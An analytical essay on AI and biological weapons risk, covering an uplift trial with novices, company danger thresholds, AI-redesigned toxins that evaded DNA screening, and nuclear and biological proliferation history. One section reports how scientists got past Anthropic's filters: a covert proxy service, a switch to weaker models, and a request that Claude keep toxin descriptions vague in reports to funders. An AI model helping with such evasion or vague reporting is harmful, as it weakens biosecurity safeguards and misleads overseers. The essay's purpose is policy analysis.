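In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes an asymmetry between attack and defence. An infectious agent spreads by itself once released, while defenders have to quickly organise detection, treatment and vaccination for huge numbers of people. He thinks they are rarely fast enough to prevent much of the damage. In its July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic warned that a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

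Speed matters in an outbreak because infections multiply. If an outbreak begins with 100 infections and doubles every five days, there are 6,400 infections after 30 days and about 410,000 after 60. A country that detects the outbreak 20 days earlier faces one-sixteenth as many infections when it starts to respond. Most computer break-ins do not multiply this way, because a gang that has stolen one hospital's records still has to attack the next hospital.

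Amodei also argues that people able to make a plague today are unlikely to want to, because they probably have a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner might want to but lacks the skill, and Amodei fears that AI will give him a virologist's ability by guiding him through weeks or months of work and helping him each time something goes wrong.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that people able to carry out a biological attack may still not do it. An attack takes patience, might infect the attacker and can't easily be aimed at particular victims. He would bet against one happening as soon as it becomes widely possible. But he considers people's reluctance weak protection when millions have access to the tools for several years.

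How weak the protection against biological attack becomes as these tools spread depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose 100 million people can use an AI model capable of guiding them through an attack, one in ten million of them tries each year, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. The world would suffer one successful attack every ten years on average. If only one in a billion tries each year, the average wait is 1,000 years. Both guesses about how many people would try sound reasonable, but they lead to very different policies.

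### Eleven months to a first dose

Covid-19 gives the best measurement of how quickly a vaccine can be developed. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine 65 days later, on 16 March. Britain gave the first dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine outside a trial on 8 December, 332 days after the sequence was published. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years.

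Designing the vaccine took very little of that time. Trials and manufacturing took most of the year, and a better AI model can only partly shorten them, because researchers still have to wait to see whether vaccinated people fall ill. By the time of that first British dose, the official death toll had reached about 1.5 million. Delivery then took much longer. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any dose. So the claim that defence takes years overstates the wait for the first doses but is about right for protecting most of the world.

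Meeting the 100-day vaccine target that many governments have endorsed would be a major improvement. For COVID-19, 100 days from the day the virus's sequence appeared was 20 April 2020, when countries had already confirmed more than two million cases. A vaccine at that point could have saved a great many lives, but it would not have prevented the pandemic.

Covid-19 was also a fairly easy target for a vaccine in one respect, since scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years. Nobody has produced a vaccine against HIV after four decades of trying, and an attacker could pick a disease that is similarly hard to vaccinate against. But some of the delay was avoidable, because governments had prepared poorly. Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the trials would succeed. A government could have factories and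 trial networks ready before the next outbreak.

### Defences that work on an unknown disease

People who are more hopeful about defence put less weight on vaccines and more on clean air, protective equipment and early detection, which a society can set up before anyone knows what the disease is.

These measures don't have to be perfect to stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected person infects three others. Starting from one case, the tenth round of transmission produces about 59,000 new cases. If cleaner air prevents half of all infections, each person infects 1.5 others and the tenth round produces about 58. If masks and other equipment then prevent half of the remaining infections, each person infects 0.75 others, and the outbreak dies out.

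Such measures also make a vaccine more useful. If each infected person would infect *R* others, an outbreak starts to shrink once about 1 − 1/*R* of the population is immune. That share is 67 per cent when *R* is 3, but only 33 per cent when cleaner air has reduced *R* to 1.5. A country would then need to vaccinate half as many people to stop the spread.

Filters and masks would work less well in practice. Family members infect each other at home, where few people have good filters, and many people would stop wearing masks. Air filters also don't protect against mosquito-borne diseases or toxins in food, so an attacker who knew that a country had cleaned its air might choose one of those.

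Amodei lists nearly the same defences (monitoring, air purification, better protective equipment and fast vaccines) and wants to develop them. He expects less of them than their advocates do, and says that safeguards on AI models will have to be the main protection until technology shifts the balance towards defence. That conclusion suits his company, which sells access to models with safeguards, but it is hard to dispute at present because no large country has installed these defences widely. Plans for clean air are a good reason to fund it, but they don't yet justify publishing a model that helps people make viruses.

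### What 153 novices could do with AI

Amodei's loner would need to learn laboratory work from a model, but written instructions leave much of it out. A beginner can read that cells must be kept free of contamination, but still has to learn how to handle a bottle without letting microbes in and what healthy cells look like under a microscope. Researchers call this tacit knowledge, and people usually acquire it by watching someone skilled and then failing a few times.

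Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI can replace that kind of teaching. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. A random half could use the internet but not AI. The others could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The participants received training only in safety. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

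The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the participants worked with a harmless virus that doctors use in gene therapy. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Share that experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27% | 12% |
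| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The experts had greatly overestimated both the novices and the AI. But the result is weaker evidence of no effect than it looks, because so few people completed the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it, but a modest benefit is most likely. For the core tasks together, the estimate was about 1.3. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and they successfully grew cells about six days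 sooner.

This range overlaps with Amodei's estimate for the same period. He wrote that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Doubling is within the trial's range and tripling is just outside it. But the two figures may measure different things, since a person can write a much better plan and still fail to keep cells alive in the laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial from that time in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

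The participants' own opinions fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment. Participants with AI lost some confidence in it over the weeks, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. The models often got the DNA work wrong, and beginners would have trouble noticing such errors. Heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter ones, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model.

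A real attacker would have a harder time in some ways. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to find equipment or carry a project through from start to finish. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, more practice with AI or some training in biology. The trial measured how people did once they had a reason to try, so it does not show how many would begin without one.

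The trial also cannot show what later models can do. Two of the models arrived only in its final weeks, and developers have released much better ones since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Later models may make fewer mistakes with DNA, novices are getting better at asking for help, and laboratory robots could eventually do some of the work that needs a steady hand. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models.

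### Newer models, mostly tested on paper

The evidence on newer models comes mainly from the companies that make them. Anthropic sorts biological and chemical danger into two levels. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophe. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

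In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success.

The most worrying result came from a defensive exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the three pairs without one produced better plans than any pair with one. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. Six pairs is a very small sample, and nobody tested the plans on plants. But if a model can make up for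 missing expertise in protecting a crop, it may be able to do the same for someone who wants to destroy one.

Mythos 5 did less well when five teams used it to write plans for a catastrophic attack. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The model favoured complicated designs, gave overly optimistic first assessments, invented some citations and recovered poorly when experts pointed out its errors. In the chemical tests, people with more expertise benefited more from it. If that is also true in biology, a better model will help a trained scientist more than an untrained loner, because the scientist can spot its mistakes. Most trained scientists are not attackers, but some work for hostile governments.

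Anthropic reached similar conclusions about later models. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) put the model at CB-1 but below CB-2, and its *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) did the same with some uncertainty. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, objects that the decision relied heavily on tests that may have involved fewer than ten experts. The objection is fair for a judgement this close, and it applies equally to the alarming results.

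Both leading American AI companies restrict access to their models' strongest biological abilities. Anthropic blocks frontier biological research in the version of Mythos 5 on general sale and is opening the full model to vetted users. It admits that a very capable and determined state would have a significant chance of getting round these limits, for instance by stealing the model's weights. OpenAI offers its specialised biology model only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*.

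Much less is known about open models. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed no human trials of this kind for DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu (now Z.ai), all of which publish weights. OpenAI did test gpt-oss-120b on written questions about practical biology before publishing it. British and American evaluators examined Kimi K3 in July 2026 and reported on hacking. There seems to be no public trial of how much any open-weight model helps a novice in a laboratory.

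The trial by Hong and colleagues offers partial evidence about open models, because its participants used models without safety filters, much as users of open models can. If open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, anyone could probably download a model about as capable as most of those in the trial by the spring of 2026. The trial suggests that such a model would give a novice modest help, but it would be rash to assume the same of an open model that matches Mythos 5.

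A company may also publish a model with dangerous biological abilities without having set out to build one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes research in which a model trained on another model's answers, a method called distillation, gained dangerous abilities, including biological ones, even when few of the answers concerned biology. The original model's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic is campaigning against distillation, so independent researchers should check this finding.

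### Virologists behind false addresses

The same report, from September 2026, describes five cases of possible misuse of Anthropic's products for biological weapons development, all involving working scientists. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish such an account about its own products. It withheld the names of people, institutions and countries, and did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

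In one case, a service gave dozens of researchers covert access to American AI models from places where Anthropic does not operate. In May, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have looked for changes that make chikungunya, a painful mosquito-borne disease, spread more easily and evade immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute.

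One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can give early warning of a natural pandemic strain, but it can also create a new one. Filters on Anthropic's better models blocked this kind of research, so the researcher used two of its weakest models. They helped mostly with clerical work and to some extent with study design.

In one of the other three cases, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a grant application on how relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity. The other two were projects on toxins. Anthropic's filters let most of this work through because they mainly screen for help with known weapons of mass harm. Both toxin projects had plausible medical aims, but in one the scientist told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports to a national research programme.

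Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks read Anthropic's report before publication. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes him as calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI. Anthropic concludes more cautiously that the cases don't show that an attack with Claude's help is imminent, but do show that states of concern are doing significant dual-use research and routinely evading its controls. The published details better support Anthropic's conclusion. In 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

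These users were also very different from Amodei's loner. They already had laboratories, colleagues and training, and AI mainly saved them time. Restriction kept the bird flu researcher on weak models, and hosting its models let Anthropic see all this. But the covert service was back within days of the ban, and its developer reprogrammed it to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. One company's safeguards delay skilled users very little if a rival will answer the same question.

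### Redesigned proteins and the DNA order

Someone with a dangerous design still has to obtain the DNA, and companies that screen their orders can refuse to supply it. Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, showed that AI could weaken this barrier in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025). They used freely available design software to rework 72 toxins and other proteins of concern into more than 70,000 variants. Screening programs that looked for similarity to known threats missed many of them.

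The team handled this the way security researchers handle a software flaw. It privately warned the companies and the makers of the screening programs, helped them write an update, and only then published, holding back the most sensitive data. The updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the variants that the team thought most likely to work. The team tested the variants only on computers, so the study doesn't show how many would have been harmful or functioned at all.

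The software that screens DNA orders is one part of biological defence that can be patched almost as quickly as a browser, but the update helps only if suppliers install it and check orders carefully. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order that contained the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. Better software would have made little difference to a supplier that ignored the result. Screening also gets harder as AI models improve. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 produced workable designs that passed at least one screening method for two of ten pathogens.

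### How southern Africa found Omicron

Most of the evidence so far concerns what attackers might gain, but widely shared capacity has also helped defenders, as it did with the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus. *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana et al., 2022) describes how teams in South Africa and Botswana that routinely sequenced virus samples found the new variant in November 2021, while infections were rising fast in Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg. The World Health Organization declared it a variant of concern within three days of the first genome going online, and within three weeks 87 countries had found it.

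South Africa had skilled sequencing laboratories, partly because of its long experience with HIV and tuberculosis, and it had linked them in a national network in 2020. Endy had proposed this kind of distributed detection in 2003. If the region's doctors had needed to send samples to Europe or America and wait, Omicron would have spread unnoticed for longer. Detection did not contain the variant, but it gave hospitals elsewhere some time to prepare and vaccine makers an early start on new versions.

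Other governments responded by restricting travel. Britain suspended flights from six southern African countries within about a day of South Africa's announcement on 25 November. A few days later, the United States barred most travellers from eight countries, a ban that lasted until the end of December. Dutch officials then found the variant in samples taken before the announcement, so it had already reached Europe. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for its ability to detect variants quickly.

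A government that has suffered for reporting an outbreak may hesitate to report the next one. If infections double every three days, a week's hesitation means about five times as many by the time other countries hear of the outbreak. So besides shared sequencing machines, countries need some assurance, such as compensation or a promise of vaccine supplies, that reporting a new disease won't leave them worse off than keeping quiet.

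### Reading DNA and writing it

Omicron suggests a rough rule that tools for detecting and analysing organisms are usually safer to spread than tools for designing or making them. A sequencing machine identifies a virus that is already present, and a diagnostic test shows who is infected, but neither can produce a virus. Publishing the results carries some risk because genetic data can help to train biological design models, but a public health laboratory gains far more from these tools than an attacker does.

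Vaccine production is also fairly safe to spread, although the risk depends on the method. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions for a small part of a virus, and that part can't infect anyone. By early 2022 Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, had made a small quantity of an mRNA vaccine modelled on Moderna's, without Moderna's help. More factories like Afrigen's would help get doses to poorer countries faster, which was the slowest stage of the response to Covid-19. A plant that grows large amounts of live virus for traditional vaccines is harder to tell apart from a weapons plant, so it needs closer inspection.

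The case for sharing tools widely is weakest for anything that helps people make a transmissible virus or make one more dangerous. This includes step-by-step help with the laboratory work, data on which mutations increase transmission, and machines that make DNA without screening. Relatively few defenders need any of these. A clinic, for example, can use a test without knowing how to build the virus it detects. A provider can check the identity of the defenders who do need them.

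General AI models are the hardest tools to classify as favouring attack or defence, because the same model can help a health ministry plan a vaccination campaign, a student grow cells and a military laboratory write a grant application. The laboratory trial suggests that openly releasing models at the level of mid-2025 adds a modest risk from novices. Even the developer of Mythos 5 is unsure how much models like it would help an expert team, and a mistake could kill millions of people. Until someone has tested a model of that ability with people in a real laboratory, there is a good case for keeping its weights private and hosting it, with its biological abilities open only to vetted users.

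## What sharing has done to relations between states

After scientists in southern Africa reported Omicron, other governments imposed travel bans, which gave every country a reason to hesitate before sharing such news again. States also react when one country passes a dual-use capability to another. The recipient may feel safer and relax, or it may use the capability to build weapons, and its enemies may act before it can build them. States have too little experience with AI to show which reaction is most likely, but they have shared nuclear and biological technology for decades.

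### Which state has reason to strike early

Sharing can reduce a lagging state's fear of the leader, but it can also give the leader reason to fear a rival that is catching up. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell explain some wars between rising and declining states as a commitment problem. The rising state can't credibly promise not to use its future strength, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it can still win.

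Two hypothetical states dispute territory worth 100. The stronger one has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today but only a 40 per cent chance once its rival has caught up, and each side would lose 10 in a war, whoever wins. Fighting now is worth 60 to the stronger state. If it waits, it can expect a settlement worth at most 50, because the rival would rather fight than concede more. So it attacks, although the war destroys 20 that the two could have divided. The rival would promise to leave it 60 for ever, but would have no reason to keep that promise once it had caught up.

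In this simple version, an early attack is worthwhile if the shift in the odds (30 points) is larger than the combined losses from the war (20). Powell stresses large and rapid shifts because two states can keep renegotiating if the gap between them closes gradually.

Under this theory, the effect of sharing AI depends on which state is gaining. If Amodei is right that an American lead could keep growing, China is the declining state, and sharing with China would weaken its reason to act early. But sharing would give America more reason to act early if China is catching up. Few leaders knowingly help a rival overtake them, so the danger arises more often when a third country sees its enemy receiving help.

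The spread of nuclear technology has led to preventive attacks. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* examines more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes, many of which were officially peaceful and under international inspection. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran to stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the Belfer Center (2025) notes that policymakers still have to ask whether Iran could rebuild its programme. This record supports Sagan's worry about preventive attacks more than Waltz's hope that the slow spread of nuclear weapons would bring stability.

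### A race in which nobody wants a disaster

Competitors can also endanger each other without attacking. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety.

Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

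If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the best choice is easy to work out. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and it now causes a disaster in an extra fraction *ε* of those. The gain and the loss balance when:

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Safety decreases with more teams or more enmity. It increases with *μ*, because a larger *μ* makes precautions a smaller handicap relative to the natural differences between teams.

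Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
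| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

Knowing their own or their rivals' capability makes teams more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind cuts them to stay in front. Extra teams usually increase the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

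Sharing can raise or lower the risk. Armstrong and colleagues list it among the ways to reduce enmity, along with joint projects and common aims. When everyone knows everything, the risk falls from 42 to 23 per cent if two hostile teams share privately and their enmity halves. If they publish instead and three more teams join the race, the risk rises slightly to 45 per cent, even though enmity has halved. On these assumptions, two rivals do better to cooperate with each other than to publish.

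The model's result about knowledge concerns a rival's capability, not its precautions, so it does not necessarily contradict Coplin's view that the United States and China are safer when each knows what the other is doing. Inspectors who could confirm that a rival was being careful might help both sides agree to slow down. The model also assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, and nobody knows what value of *e* describes the United States and China, so it is more useful for showing the direction of an effect than its size.

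### Atoms for Peace

The best-measured case of states sharing a dangerous technology began in December 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that countries share the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Through the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States helped other countries with reactors, fuel and training. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

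The bargain is risky because the same technology can serve peaceful and military purposes. Power reactors produce plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract for a bomb. An enrichment plant can make either reactor fuel or uranium for a weapon. The treaty lets its members own both kinds of plant if they submit to inspection.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. After also studying India and Pakistan, Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

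Some help is much more direct. In his 2010 book *Exporting the Bomb*, Matthew Kroenig linked the spread of nuclear weapons to what he calls sensitive assistance, meaning bomb designs or the technology for enrichment or reprocessing. From the late 1950s, France secretly helped Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing plant. In the early 1980s, China gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs. Such help unsurprisingly matters, since it provides the parts of a bomb programme that are hardest to make. Fuhrmann's claim is more troubling for anyone who wants to share peaceful technology, because it covers ordinary cooperation.

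Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about nuclear power itself. He compared countries that had a power reactor operating or under construction with countries that had neither:

| | With a reactor | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
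| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of seeking a bomb in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The apparent support for Fuhrmann in the first row rests on about four new weapons programmes in 780 country-years with reactors, against 11 in 5,418 without. Countries with reactors are also richer and more industrialised. After Miller adjusted for that, their odds of starting a weapons programme were about 1.4 times those of other countries, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. When he counted only operating reactors, the raw difference reversed, with programmes starting in 0.17 per cent of country-years with a reactor and 0.25 per cent of those without. Miller acknowledges that so few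 cases make any effect hard to detect, so his results are better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one.

Miller argues that reactors make a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build, because they attract spies and inspectors and leave the owner dependent on foreign fuel. When he wrote, 31 countries had operational nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about their nuclear programme, most said Taiwan had to comply, because reactors would soon provide half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea gave up its weapons programme in the same decade, partly under a similar threat. Both also relied on the United States for protection, which gave them another reason to comply and makes them easy cases for Miller's argument.

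Intelligence analysts were right roughly a third of the time whether or not a country had a reactor, but when it did, their mistakes were more often overestimates. Overestimating a programme may bring sanctions in time, but it may also persuade an enemy to bomb a reactor that was only generating electricity.

A country that wants to avoid this attention can work in secret. After Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq obtained enrichment technology largely unnoticed. In 1983 the CIA found no weapons programme there, having assumed that Iraq would need a large foreign reactor. Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude bomb when the 1991 Gulf War led to the end of its programme.

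### Why the nuclear studies disagree

Fuhrmann and Miller measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, including those for research and training. More than 20 countries in his data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. They gained some knowledge but no industry that anyone could threaten to cut off. Miller left out research reactors and studied countries that had much more to lose from a cutoff.

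Both can therefore be right. Knowledge makes a weapons programme easier, while dependence on a supplier gives a country more to lose by starting one, and countries with working nuclear power stations have both the knowledge and the dependence. On this reading, a supplier that wants to share safely should provide something the recipient needs continually and can't easily make for itself. The United States did this deliberately by keeping enriched uranium cheap, which encouraged countries such as Sweden to choose reactors that ran on American fuel. From 1978 it also refused nuclear exports to countries that did not accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities.

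Dependence on a nuclear supplier restrains a state only if the supplier uses that leverage. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all built nuclear weapons while they had nuclear energy programmes. The United States never imposed sanctions on France, and it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when other interests mattered more.

Competition among suppliers also weakens the threat. Of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide in 2017, only four were export sales by American companies. A buyer that dislikes American conditions can buy from Russia instead, so Miller advises the United States not to demand that buyers publicly promise to give up enrichment and reprocessing.

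The same argument surrounds the nuclear agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia had signed by July 2026. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) says the agreement's terms would limit inspectors' ability to detect possible weapons work, and that a separate safeguards agreement would probably give American officials no access to secret sites. *Trump Risks Aiding and Abetting a Nuclear Arms Race*, published by the advocacy institute JINSA, cites the nuclear expert David Albright's view that American help may still be the least bad outcome if the alternative is help from a country such as Pakistan. JINSA responds that the deal could undermine the long-standing American aim of slowing the spread of nuclear weapons.

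Albright's argument resembles the argument that American AI models should be published because Chinese ones are available anyway. It is stronger in the nuclear case because an American fuel supplier keeps some influence afterwards, while a publisher of open weights keeps very little.

### A weapon the richest country gave up

A leading state can also decide that it doesn't want anyone to have a technology. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. It had been one of the largest in the world and covered human diseases, a cattle virus and fungi that attack wheat and rye. American leaders "chose to walk away from that capability", the biosecurity expert Gigi Kwik Gronvall says in an article republished by Portside.

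Among the reasons Endy described for that decision, cost is the most relevant to sharing. A cheap weapon that can kill huge numbers of people adds little to the power of a country with hydrogen bombs, but it could greatly strengthen a country without them. Research by the richest country would also show others that such a weapon could work, and some of the methods would probably leak, so the United States would have been paying for research that helped its weaker enemies arm themselves.

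The argument for renouncing a weapon differs from the case for controlled access, because a state that never develops the weapon has nothing to leak. It applies most easily to a technology with no use except as a weapon. Nixon gave up biological weapons, whose military value was doubtful, and kept the defensive research. A government that renounced advanced AI would also give up medicines, software and a great deal of money.

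The renunciation helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force on 26 March 1975 and had 189 member states by May 2025, according to *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*. The Soviet Union joined the convention but continued a secret programme that lasted more than six decades in all and employed tens of thousands of people. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), report that American intelligence grossly underestimated the programme. They count ten active state programmes in the late 1970s, more than at any other time, when the convention was already in force.

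American restraint led to a treaty but not to Soviet restraint. The United States still lost little from holding back, because it could rely on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country without another deterrent would have taken a bigger risk.

### A treaty that forbids and promotes exchange

The convention contains a bargain like the NPT's. Article III forbids members to transfer biological weapons to anyone or help anyone make them. Article X commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and gives them the right to take part in it.

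These duties conflict because the convention defines a weapon largely by its purpose. As the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* explains, the convention bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. This wording helpfully covers agents that nobody had invented in 1972. But selling a fermenter to a vaccine factory may fulfil Article X, while selling the same machine to a concealed weapons programme would break Article III, so the seller has to judge what the buyer intends. A government that refuses a sale can cite Article III, and the buyer can cite Article X in response. Developing countries have long complained that export controls such as the Australia Group's lists deny them what Article X promises.

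The NPT has the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites and provides technical help. The biological convention has no comparable agency for either task. *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that, as a result, each member decides for itself what the article covers and whether it has complied. Members have set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Until they reach an agreement, a country that shares biotechnology gets no inspections in return, so sharing can't provide the reassurance it sometimes did with reactors.

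Inspections would also be harder to design. Cross and Carus use the political scientist Tristan Volpe's idea of an arms control "dead zone" for technologies that are common throughout the civilian economy and whose military work looks like civilian work. Inspectors would then need costly and intrusive access, and could still miss a violation. Much of AI probably falls into the dead zone too.

### Do scientific advances create weapons programmes?

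In an article provisionally titled *The Biological Weapons Paradox*, Cross and Carus argue that new biological tools do not push states into building weapons. If they did, sharing those tools would be very dangerous. Cross and Carus argue that governments have mostly avoided biological weapons because the weapons are not much use in war, and that international disapproval is a weaker reason.

The historical record gives them considerable support. Only about two dozen countries have had biological weapons programmes since 1900. Most of these programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never produced an effective weapon. Only Japan has used such weapons on a large scale, against China in the Second World War. In April 2025 the American government said that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, that Iran still intended to pursue one, and that some Chinese activities raised concerns.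 Even counting all four, the number of programmes has fallen well below its late-1970s peak, while biologists have learned to edit genes and the price of made-to-order DNA has collapsed.

Cross and Carus also find little sign of the security dilemma. For a decade, Russia has accused the United States and others of running secret biological weapons programmes, but no country appears to have started its own in response. Many past programmes began when an influential scientist persuaded a government to pay for one, and governments found a military purpose for some of them only afterwards.

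The weakest part of Cross and Carus's evidence is their count of present programmes. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect small covert programmes and have often been badly wrong about large ones. Historians compiled the figure of ten for the late 1970s with decades of hindsight and the confessions of former governments, which nobody has had for 2025. If outsiders know of only half of today's programmes, the four counted would mean a true total of eight, close to the old peak.

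The argument that biological weapons have little military value is also based on older weapons. A state might value new ones more if it could protect its own people or choose its victims more precisely. Cross and Carus answer that new technology has not been proven to have such effects. Hong and colleagues have since run one practical test in a laboratory, but the participants were novices, and a state would employ experts.

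It is also hard to tell whether states avoid these weapons because they are of little use or because others disapprove of them, since in either case few states would build them and those few would hide them. In SIGNAL Media's *Biotechnology*, James Revill of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research gives more weight to a psychological taboo on the hostile use of biology. The reason matters for policy because, if disapproval is the main restraint, a single well-known programme could weaken it and encourage others. If the weapons don't work well enough, technical progress is the greater danger.

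The record suggests that better tools alone rarely make a government want biological weapons, though they could help one that already does. This fits Fuhrmann's finding that peaceful nuclear aid mattered most for countries that felt threatened. A supplier should therefore worry more about who the recipient's enemies are than about how advanced the equipment is. Cross and Carus also expect states interested in biological weapons to use them mostly in small covert operations, such as assassinations, sabotage and attacks on crops, which need less technology than a battlefield weapon.

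### Uranium can be counted

The nuclear bargain depended on physical facts that biology and AI only partly share:

| | Nuclear energy | Biology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Usually none, because microbes multiply and machines can make DNA | Advanced chips, but copying finished weights costs almost nothing |
| What an inspector can count | Reactors and nuclear material | Laboratories and equipment, which rarely reveal their purpose | Chips and large data centres, but not copies of a model |
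| What a supplier can cut off | Fuel and parts | Some supplies, repairs and DNA orders | Hosted access, repairs and new chips |

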